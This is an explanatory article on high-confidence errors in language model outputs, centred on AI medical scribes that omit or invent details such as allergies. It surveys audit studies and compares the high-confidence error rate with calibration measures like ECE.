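# High-confidence errors in language model outputs: what they are and how to measure their rate

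## Confidence, calibration and missing content

A high-confidence error is an output that a language model presents as certain but that is wrong or omits required content. The high-confidence error rate is the share of all assessed outputs that are high-confidence errors. Researchers have mostly studied confidence and missing content separately. They tend to measure confidence on short questions with a single right answer, and they usually don't record it when they study missing content.

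A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (roughly a word or part of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this process checks the result against the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data had none. An AI scribe is software built around a language model. It transcribes the recording of a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reads, corrects and signs.

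### One consultation, three notes

In an invented consultation, a 46-year-old woman sees her doctor about a cough and fever that have lasted nine days. The doctor asks about allergies, and she says that penicillin gave her hives and swollen lips when she was twenty. The doctor listens to her chest, suspects a bacterial infection, prescribes doxycycline (which is not a penicillin) and asks her to come back in a week if she is no better. The scribe's note reads well and covers the cough, fever, examination, prescription and follow-up, but it omits the penicillin allergy.

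There are at least three ways for the allergy to be missing:

- The false note has the line "No known drug allergies."
- The silent note has no line about allergies.
- The assured note has no line about allergies either, and it ends: "This is a complete record of the history, medication and allergies discussed."

The error in the false note is a commission, meaning content that the output adds or alters without support in the source. Many writers call an invented statement a hallucination. Anyone with the transcript can identify the incorrect sentence. The false note technically omits the allergy too, so anyone counting errors has to decide beforehand whether it counts as one error or two.

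The silent note has an omission, which means it leaves out needed content that the source established. Every sentence in it is true, so a checker can find the fault only by comparing the note with a list of what it had to contain. Allergy status belongs on that list when a visit ends in a prescription. The assured note has the same omission and also contains a false sentence about the note itself. A checker can test that sentence, but it doesn't indicate that the missing item concerns penicillin.

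Real scribes produce notes like these. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and examined the 565 resulting notes. Allergies and medication lists were the largest cluster of failures, accounting for 111 of 618 verified findings, or about 47 distinct errors after the researchers merged repeats. In one case, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note had a prescription and no allergy status. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an answer about allergies that is inaudible on the recording, yet the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a later clinician to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

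### What confidence can mean

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. Its sources include a number that the model reports when the user asks for it and a probability that software computes from the model's output. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) collected both on 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions, using a score that the model wrote beside its answer and the probability that it had assigned to the letter of the chosen option. The two may differ. The model generates the written score token by token, just as it generates the answer.

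Most readers of a clinical note see only its wording, which is the remaining place to look for signs of confidence. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions, each in a clear and a vague form, to five open-weight models in May 2026 (Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B). Two raters coded how sure each answer sounded, and the models were not asked for a confidence score. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but the absence of a hedge did not make an answer reliable.

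In the same data, the share of wrong answers that were "confident" depends heavily on what counts as sounding certain. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". Another 73.2% also had no hedge but fell into a middle category, which combined plain statements with answers containing "likely" or "generally". That share is therefore 2.1% if certainty has to be explicit, and up to 75.3% if a flat statement is enough. The problem is probably worse in clinical notes, which are normally written in flat statements. "No known drug allergies" reads the same whether the patient denied any allergy or the model filled a gap.

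When confidence is a number, someone has to choose the lowest value at which an output counts as certain. This value is the confidence threshold, written τ.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct outputs. A confidence of 0.9 is useful only if outputs with that score are right about nine times in ten. Dawid's 1982 statistics paper, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the standard definition. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events they assigned a probability of 30% happen, and the same holds at other probabilities.

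Weather forecasts are a natural example of calibration because the outcome is known the next day. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 different days, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90 of them and overconfident if it rains on only 70. Bickel and Kim ran this kind of check in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008), using 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 0.4 and 0.9 were well calibrated, while those below 0.3 and above 0.9 were not. A forecaster can therefore be reliable in the middle of the scale but unreliable at the top, where high-confidence errors occur.

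Good calibration does not remove those errors either. The perfectly calibrated forecaster above still promised rain on ten dry days. A language model with the same record makes ten high-confidence errors in every hundred answers that it gives at 0.9, if τ is 0.9 or lower. Nor does calibration reveal anything about a single note, since it describes a collection of outputs. Models also differ. In the exam-question study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on 82–84% of questions and reported confidence slightly below that, so a model can err on the side of caution. (GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and multiple-choice questions are a long way from clinical notes.)

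### Unknown unknowns

Well before chatbots, machine-learning researchers studied confident errors in classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories and attach a confidence score to each decision. They called these errors "unknown unknowns". The usual way to find a classifier's mistakes was to check the cases with the lowest scores, which misses the confident mistakes. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find them. Workers submitted web pages that they expected a hate-speech detector to misjudge, and earned a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the detector's confidence in its wrong answer. About 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over the confidence range. For a detector of adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that the workers found were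 cases where the classifier had been 100% confident. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated the search. They give the example of a classifier trained on pictures that include black dogs and white or brown cats but no white dogs. It learns to go by colour, so it labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Because such errors cluster, their algorithm groups similar cases above a confidence threshold, asks a human for the true label of a few, and then checks more cases from the groups where errors turn up.

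*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) raises an objection to this definition that still applies: some confident errors are to be expected, because a score of 0.9 implies one mistake in ten. On that view, one should look for regions where confident errors are more common than the scores predict. That is a sensible target for someone repairing a model, but a clinic using the model still needs the total number of confident errors, including those the scores predict.

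### Abstention and coverage

A model can abstain by declining to answer or by marking an item as unknown. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a model that declines nearly everything will make very few errors.

Sadi and colleagues found that coverage, the share of questions the models answered, fell from 98.3% to 66.3% when they made clear questions vague. For example, they changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply to the vague version is to ask which chief, and they counted such a request as an abstention. The models still answered most of the vague questions, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong.

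Figures from *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) show the trade-off between errors and answers most clearly. Okutomi set τ at 0.8 and asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model since replaced, 532 short yes-or-no questions under three sets of instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Coverage | Correct answers, share of all questions | Wrong at confidence 0.8 or more, share of all questions |
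| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 100% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| Abstain if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Criticise the answer first, then answer or abstain | 57.1% | 38.5% | 6.4% |

Permission to abstain removed most of the high-confidence errors. It also halved the number of correct answers.

A model writing a document can abstain on one item and write the rest. For the woman with the cough, the note could have had the line "Allergy status: not established". That would have been a poor note, since she did answer the question, but it would have warned the next reader that the item was open. Leaving out the allergy altogether is not an abstention the reader can use, because nothing on the page shows that an item is open. In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues found notes with invented details in place of missing information. One patient's name was inaudible on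 the recording, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

### Confidence in text that is not there

All the kinds of confidence described so far apply to words in the output. For the line "No known drug allergies", software can compute the probability of the tokens, a user can ask the model how sure it is of that sentence, and a rater can judge how certain the sentence sounds. The silent note has no such line, so none of these measures can be applied to the omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that an omission "leaves no text to point at". They were writing about a second model that checks the note, but the same applies to the confidence of the model that wrote it.

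Methods built for long answers also miss omitted content. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) explains that long answers should be scored claim by claim because one score for a whole response cannot show which claims are wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method in which the model splits its answer into separate factual claims and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. This helps identify false claims, but content the model left out gets no score. The note that omits the allergy could score 0.99 on every claim, and all of those scores could be justified.

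Filtering sentences by confidence scores can create omissions. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a chest X-ray report. When they kept only the sentences scored 10, the share of sentences supported by the radiologist's own report rose from 0.421 to 0.642. But only 53 of 6,317 sentences were left, and a score for the whole report, which also falls when findings are missing, dropped from 0.262 to 0.097.

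The same researchers also trained a version that gives one confidence value for the entire report. This value can cover an omission, because a missing finding makes the report worse and an accurate score would be lower. If the silent note came with a whole-note confidence of 0.95 and τ were 0.9, it would meet the definition of a high-confidence error, though the value would not show where the gap was. Without a whole-note value, or an assurance like the one in the assured note, a checker can establish that the allergy is missing but not that the model was certain.

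Another approach is to attach the score to the source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a checking layer for medical summaries that flags unsupported sentences in the summary, and also flags sentences in the source that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. For the silent note, the flag would go on the patient's own words about penicillin. This is a good way to show a clinician where to look, but the score behind the flag comes from a second model (GPT-5-mini, checking summaries by Llama 3.3 70B). It measures the checker's confidence that something was omitted, so the confidence of the model that wrote the summary remains unknown.

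Some evidence suggests that the absence of text itself causes the trouble. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, along with a copy from which some lines or numbers had been cut, and asked for the missing pieces. Models did far worse at this than at spotting inserted lines. When the researchers put a visible marker at each cut, scores rose by 35.7% on average across the three models tested with markers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced). The researchers hypothesize that these models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and missing text leaves nothing to relate. As Fox and colleagues point out, a checker of clinical notes cannot add the marker afterwards because it does not know where text is missing. A note template with a fixed "Allergies" heading might mark the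 gap in advance, since an empty heading is visible.

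## Why confident gaps matter in clinical and other official records

In the invented consultation, the note that omits the woman's reaction to penicillin does no harm on the day the scribe writes it, because the doctor heard her describe the reaction and prescribed something else. The note could harm her later if the doctor signs it without noticing the gap and someone who was not in the room relies on it, taking the missing line to mean that she has no allergy.

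### From the draft to the next reader

A draft with a gap still has complete sentences and ends with a plan, so it looks like any other draft. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) write in *First, do NOHARM*, a study of AI medical advice, that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

Physicians vary a lot in how much of an AI-drafted note they change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 individual notes. Physicians left 14.9% of these exactly as drafted, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. One physician changed 1.9% on average, and another changed 69.3%.

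A doctor may leave a note unedited because the draft is good. When physicians in the same pilot rated 356 drafts, they had no concerns about 68% of them. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, point out that a low edit rate can mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine produces). They also warn that human review can fail when staff are overloaded or their attention fades. In one project they cite, the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for safety had at least one error that a therapist needed to check. Looking for omissions is especially unattractive to a busy doctor because going back over the consultation uses up the time the scribe was supposed to save. Yet much of the case for using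 scribes depends on clinicians checking the notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians considered their scribe safe provided that someone examined each note before submitting it.

Now suppose the woman returns two years later with an infected cut and sees a different doctor, who finds no allergy in the note. Whether the doctor can reasonably conclude that she has none depends on how often the scribe omits a reported allergy. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients report a penicillin allergy and the scribe omits five of those reports. The other 900 patients have no allergy to record, so 905 notes list no allergy. A reader who assumes that these patients have no allergy is right about 900 of them, which is often enough to keep making the assumption, but the other five are at risk of being given penicillin.

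Instructions to the scribe can make silence harder to interpret. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested a prompt that told the model to leave out any section for which the transcript had no information. Under that rule, a missing section can mean that nobody raised the topic or that the model overlooked the answer. (The same prompt did tell the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies.)

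The gap can also spread to later records. Clinicians have long copied text from old notes into new ones, and *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) describes how this carries errors from one visit to the next. It argues that AI errors may be less conspicuous than a clinician's own and so more likely to spread unnoticed. This is a prediction, not a measurement, but it is plausible for omissions in particular, because a missing allergy leaves no line to question, unlike a written "No known drug allergies". Software now also carries information forward by condensing notes into discharge summaries and charts into overviews, and a faithful summary of a note that omits an allergy will omit it too.

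Other safeguards may catch the gap, since the second doctor may ask again or the pharmacy may have a record. The studies below graded the harm an error could have caused if nobody had corrected it. None of them followed a gap from a draft to an injured patient.

### How often content goes missing

Asgari and colleagues made the most detailed count, using 450 notes on mock consultations, mostly in primary care. GPT-4 (version 0613, long since replaced) generated the notes in 18 experiments, which varied the prompt and the workflow and used 25 transcripts each. For each note, two doctors checked whether the transcript supported every sentence and whether the note covered every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

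The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of those (44%) were major. They found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those (16.7%) were major. About a third of the major omissions concerned the patient's background, a category that includes allergies and medication.

The average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations. The headline rates put the two in the opposite order, at 0.58% for major omissions and 0.65% for major hallucinations, because omissions are measured against transcript sentences and hallucinations against note sentences, and there were nearly four times as many transcript sentences. The per-note figures are more useful to someone who reads notes, although they may overstate the number of missing facts, since a patient can spend several sentences on one fact.

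Results also varied widely around the averages. One prompt produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes, and a later revision of it produced none. The 450 notes appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product. They refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for scoring, so the best prompts would probably do worse on new patients.

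Taylor reports figures from real visits in the Davis pilot, where physicians rated their own drafts, typically about four hours after seeing the patient. They reported omissions in 64 of the 356 notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). Another 33 notes (9.3%) had inaccurate content based on something that did come up in the visit, such as a remark attributed to the wrong person. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included. Physicians who had forgotten a detail were unlikely to notice that the draft lacked it, so the 18% omission rate may well be too low.

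The next document in the chain is the discharge summary. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 (again version 0613) summarize doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. The median length fell from about 800 words to 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note and found omissions of relevant content in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and other inaccuracies in 10%, while 33% had no errors. The missing items included a heart murmur and a concern about a Tylenol (paracetamol) overdose. The prompt included an instruction not to add anything that was not in the note, but none about leaving things out.

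Williams and colleagues ran the same notes through the older GPT-3.5-turbo. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, the share of summaries with hallucinations fell from 64% to 42% and the share with inaccuracies from 36% to 10%, but the share with omissions only fell from 50% to 47%. Some of this may be due to length, since GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter. The pattern may not hold for current models, but it is a reason not to treat a drop in hallucinations as evidence that omissions have dropped too.

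A doctor who has never met the patient may read an AI summary of the whole chart. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians who tried such a tool, running on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, in August and September 2024. The comments covered 147 summaries and included 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and only 5 about hallucinated or erroneous information. Another 27 concerned technical limits, chiefly a cap of 8,192 tokens on notes and summary together, which kept the tool from reading long charts. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the source notes. These figures count comments and are not error rates, and the physicians could only comment on gaps they noticed.

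Evaluators tested 20 AI scribes on simulated consultations before the province of Ontario recommended them to doctors in 2024. Seventeen missed important details about patients' mental health that were in the recordings, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026, reporting on the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, 2026). A product was counted even if it made the mistake only once, so these counts don't measure how many notes had gaps.

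None of these note and summary audits recorded the model's confidence, so their error rates give only an upper bound on the rate of high-confidence errors. For example, 67% of the GPT-4 emergency summaries had at least one error. The share with a high-confidence error could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 67% at any threshold τ.

### How serious the gaps are

Most of the missing content was minor. One senior physician scored each GPT-4 error in the emergency summaries for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The mean score was 0.57, between "no potential for harm" and "emotional distress or inconvenience". It was 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations.

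Although the mean score was low, three errors scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher. Two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. The third was a hallucination, which scored 6. GPT-4 filled in a redacted part of the note and gave stroke as the likely cause of vertigo in a patient who had a migraine.

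Whether hallucinations or omissions are more dangerous depends partly on whether they are compared per error or in total. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because 44% of them were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. That is right for a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more numerous that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. The 77% figure is more useful to a clinic that wants to know where its serious errors come from.

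Wu and colleagues found a similar share for medical advice, with omissions accounting for more than 80% of severe errors. They built 100 cases from real written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated possible actions on a nine-point scale. Leaving out an action they considered appropriate counted as an omission, and it was severe only if all three had rated it so. In tests from May and June 2026, 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

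This figure may not apply directly to records. The study counted an omission when a model left out a step that specialists considered necessary, whereas an omission in a note is something the patient or doctor said that the note leaves out. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

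| Study | System tested | What counts as serious | Serious commissions | Serious omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (version 0613), notes | Could change diagnosis or management | 84 sentences | 286 sentences |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (version 0613), discharge summaries | Harm score of 4 or more out of 7 | 1 error | 2 errors |
| Taylor | AI scribe, July–August 2024, notes | Severity of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 14 ratings | 7 ratings |
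| Wu and colleagues | 24 systems, May–June 2026, advice | Severe by unanimous rating | Under 20% of severe errors | Over 80% of severe errors |

The Davis pilot is the exception. Its 14 commissions are nine hallucinations and five misused remarks from the visit. Perhaps that scribe left out fewer important things. The method is another likely reason, because the physicians there worked from memory, while the other three studies compared the output with a source text or a prepared list. The serious omissions that the physicians did report were obvious. One draft did not mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

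### What people leave out

Doctors also write incomplete notes. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes on each. They were not told that a doctor had written one of the five. The doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. Notes from the software of the time, which was much weaker than GPT-4, averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions.

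The figure of 3.9 omissions is uncertain, though, because the five clinicians did not agree well on what was missing. Their agreement score was 0.374, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the lowest value statisticians usually accept. Some wanted a thorough record and others wanted only the most important facts, so part of the count reflects the clinicians' preferences.

Asgari and colleagues use these figures to argue that their best prompts did better than people, but they compare only the model's major errors with a human count that covers omissions of every size. With minor omissions included, their two best set-ups left out 2.2 and 3.4 transcript sentences per note, which is much closer to the human count of 3.9, though that count is in facts rather than sentences. In one of their own experiments, clinicians also wrote notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's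 but fewer omissions. This is probably the fairer comparison because the same team judged both. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) also reports higher scores for physicians' notes than for AI notes, with 4.16 versus 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and 4.50 versus 4.06 for patient safety.

A person can also create a gap that was not in the AI's output. In a randomised study with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its appropriate recommendations out of their own plans.

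Doctors also leave things out of their notes, which is a good argument against banning AI scribes for being incomplete but a weaker reason to stop measuring their omissions. One doctor's gaps affect that doctor's patients, and colleagues may learn what to expect from the notes, whereas a scribe that tends to drop a certain kind of detail will do so in the notes of every clinician who uses it.

### A report to a children's court

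Courts also rely on written records, and often have less chance to check the source. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the privacy regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, describes one case. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which had to decide whether a young child needed protection. The parents faced charges relating to sexual offences, and the department had received a report that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The court report instead presented the doll as a strength of the parents' care, under the heading of "age-appropriate toys".

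This is an error of commission, because the text turned evidence of danger into evidence of good parenting. It also shows how an omission can cause harm, since a statement that parents have given their child a suitable toy may be true but leave out the one fact that changes its meaning. OVIC found that the report downplayed the risk to the child, though this did not change the outcome of the case. It also found that the department had breached a privacy principle that requires reasonable steps to keep personal information "accurate, complete and up to date". Completeness is therefore part of the legal standard for such a record in Victoria.

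The report had already gone to the court when a legal officer read it before a further hearing about a week later and noticed deficiencies that pointed to a language model. The signs OVIC lists include odd sentence structure and wording that did not fit the worker's training. A report with the same gap but better prose might have gone unnoticed. When the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit, it found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT to draft documents.

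## How to define the rate, and how it differs from calibration error

The audits in the previous section recorded errors but not confidence. Suppose a clinic has, for every note, a verdict on whether it is in error and a confidence for the note as a whole. Calculating the rate is then easy. The harder part is deciding what counts as an error and what to divide by, and published studies differ on both.

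### The formula

Number the outputs from 1 to N. Let eᵢ be 1 if output i is in error and 0 if it is not, and let cᵢ be its confidence. For a threshold τ, the high-confidence error rate (HCER) is

HCER = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ = 1 and cᵢ ≥ τ)

Here I is an indicator that equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the outputs that are both wrong and confident, and dividing by N gives their share of all assessed outputs. Self-reported and computed confidence can produce different rates, so anyone who publishes an HCER should say which kind of confidence they used.

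For an exam question, eᵢ is 1 when the model picks the wrong option. For a document, eᵢ must also be 1 when a critical item is missing. The grading instructions of Fox and colleagues define an omission as critical if it could plausibly change something like the diagnosis, the treatment, the urgency or the safety of a prescription, and they list allergies as an example. Fox and colleagues also instruct graders not to penalise a note for leaving out small talk, or for recording once what the patient said three times. By this test, eᵢ is 1 for the silent note about the woman with the cough.

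*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) applies a similar rule to invoices and bank statements. It counts a critical field as an error if it is missing, superfluous, unsupported or attached to the wrong entity. The framework is purely theoretical, but it covers two practical details that are easy to get wrong.

The definition should specify the unit, because high confidence in each part of a document does not imply high confidence in the whole. If a note has 20 critical items and each independently has a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. A clinic that counts errors per note therefore needs a confidence score for each note. The definition should also specify how to handle outputs that have no confidence score. Lonkar treats a missing score as unavailable. If a clinic entered it as zero,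 its HCER would fall every time the software failed to record a score.

### Three rates from the same errors

One set of high-confidence errors can produce three quite different percentages:

- The HCER divides them by all outputs assessed. It gives the number of confidently wrong notes to expect in every hundred.
- The conditional error rate divides them by the high-confidence outputs only. It tells a reader how far to trust a note that arrives with high confidence.
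- The confident share of errors divides them by all errors. It tells a clinic how many of its errors it would miss by reviewing only the low-confidence notes.

The HCER equals the conditional error rate times the share of outputs at or above τ, and also the overall error rate times the share of errors at or above τ. It therefore cannot exceed the overall error rate, which is a useful check on published figures.

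Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports data on six fairly recent models. Each model answered 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents three times, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows two of the models in the easier condition, where the folder held only the documents they needed. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy in each confidence band.

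| At τ = 0.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall error rate | 21 of 123 (17.1%) | 13 of 123 (10.6%) |
| HCER | 21 of 123 (17.1%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| Conditional error rate | 21 of 123 (17.1%) | 5 of 97 (5.2%) |
| Confident share of errors | 21 of 21 (100%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or above, so its confidence didn't help identify the wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was more informative, but its HCER depends heavily on the threshold. Seven of its 20 answers with confidence in the 80s were wrong, so lowering τ to 0.8 raises the HCER from 4.1% to 9.8%. The measured HCERs are probably too high for both models, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

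In the harder condition, the folder also held irrelevant documents. Sánchez reports that 72% of the wrong answers there had a confidence of 80 or more. That is 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a recorded confidence. Divided by all 737 scored answers, the same 120 errors give an HCER of about 16%. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who saw them in separate articles could easily think that they described different systems. (A provisional regrading lowered the 72% to about 50%.)

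The conditional rate can also barely change when the HCER changes a lot. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a small model that labels computer log sessions as normal or anomalous, and it uses "confident error rate" to mean the conditional rate at 0.9. On one set of about 178 withheld records, 37.1% of the 70 confident predictions were wrong. After a fitting step that lowered many of the scores, only 18 predictions were confident, and 33.3% of them were wrong. The HCER therefore fell from about 15% to about 3%. The paper warns against comparing conditional rates between systems that are confident on different shares of their cases.

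None of the three rates shows what kind of error the model makes. In the main test in *Lev-3B*, the model confidently called 2,105 anomalous sessions normal but raised only 84 confident false alarms. A scribe's errors could be just as lopsided, which is a good reason to report omissions and commissions separately.

The conditional rate also depends on the subject matter. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports it for a single model on several question sets. Of the model's answers with confidence of 0.9 or above, 3.9% were wrong on biology questions, 7.5% on cybersecurity questions and 38.1% on questions about the scientific literature, though the last group had only 21 such answers. A clinic that measured its scribe's rate on routine follow-up visits should not expect the same rate for new patients.

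A review of low-confidence outputs misses the errors a model makes with high confidence, and the share of errors made with high confidence also varies between models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models spot invented statements. Only 10% of the errors of one model, clef, had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a review of everything below 0.9 would have reached the other 90%. The errors of GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were most common in the highest confidence band, which such a review would exclude.

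### Two models with the same number of errors

Expected calibration error (ECE) also combines confidence and correctness, and studies report it far more often than any of these rates. To compute it, sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence, usually called bins. If bin k has nₖ outputs, of which a share aₖ is correct, and their average confidence is sₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − sₖ|

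Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. An ECE of 0 means that accuracy equals mean confidence in every bin.

Suppose Model A writes 1,000 notes. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 60 of those are wrong. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.7, and 60 of those are wrong too. Accuracy in the first bin is 740/800 = 0.925, which differs from the stated confidence by 0.025. Accuracy in the second is 140/200 = 0.7, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.02, which most people would consider excellent. At τ = 0.9, the HCER is 60/1,000 = 6%, the conditional error rate is 60/800 = 7.5%, and half of the errors are high-confidence.

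Model B also makes 120 errors in 1,000 notes, but its reported confidence is always 0.6. Its accuracy is 0.88, so its ECE is 0.28, which is very poor. Its HCER at τ = 0.9 is 0. Model C also makes 120 errors, and its reported confidence is always 0.88.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.9 on 800 notes, 0.7 on 200 | 0.6 on all | 0.88 on all |
| Errors | 120 | 120 | 120 |
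| ECE | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 |
| HCER at τ = 0.9 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional error rate at τ = 0.9 | 7.5% | undefined | undefined |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.106 |

Model C scores best of the three on both ECE and HCER, but its confidence is useless for deciding which notes to check. *JUCAL* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both point out that a model can get a perfect ECE score by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every case.

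ECE is also a poor guide to the number of confident errors. Model A's small ECE comes entirely from underconfidence, since it is right 92.5% of the time when it reports 90%. If it made 80 errors at 0.9 instead of 60, its ECE would improve to 0 while its HCER rose to 8%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a very accurate model can score well without ever signalling doubt. For example, a scribe that gets 97% of notes right and always reports 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, although all its errors are high-confidence errors. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident outputs in the same bin can cancel out.

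The HCER has the opposite weakness because giving every output low confidence lowers it without helping anyone. Suppose a clinic reviews every note below 0.9 and the reviewers catch every error they see. With Model A, they check 200 notes and catch 60 errors, leaving 60 in the notes they don't check. With Model B, they have to check all 1,000 notes, which they could have done without a confidence score. If they have no time to check Model B's notes and sign them all anyway, all 120 errors enter the records, but the HCER is still 0. It becomes 12% if the clinic lowers τ to 0.6. An HCER is therefore hard to interpret without the share of outputs at or above τ.

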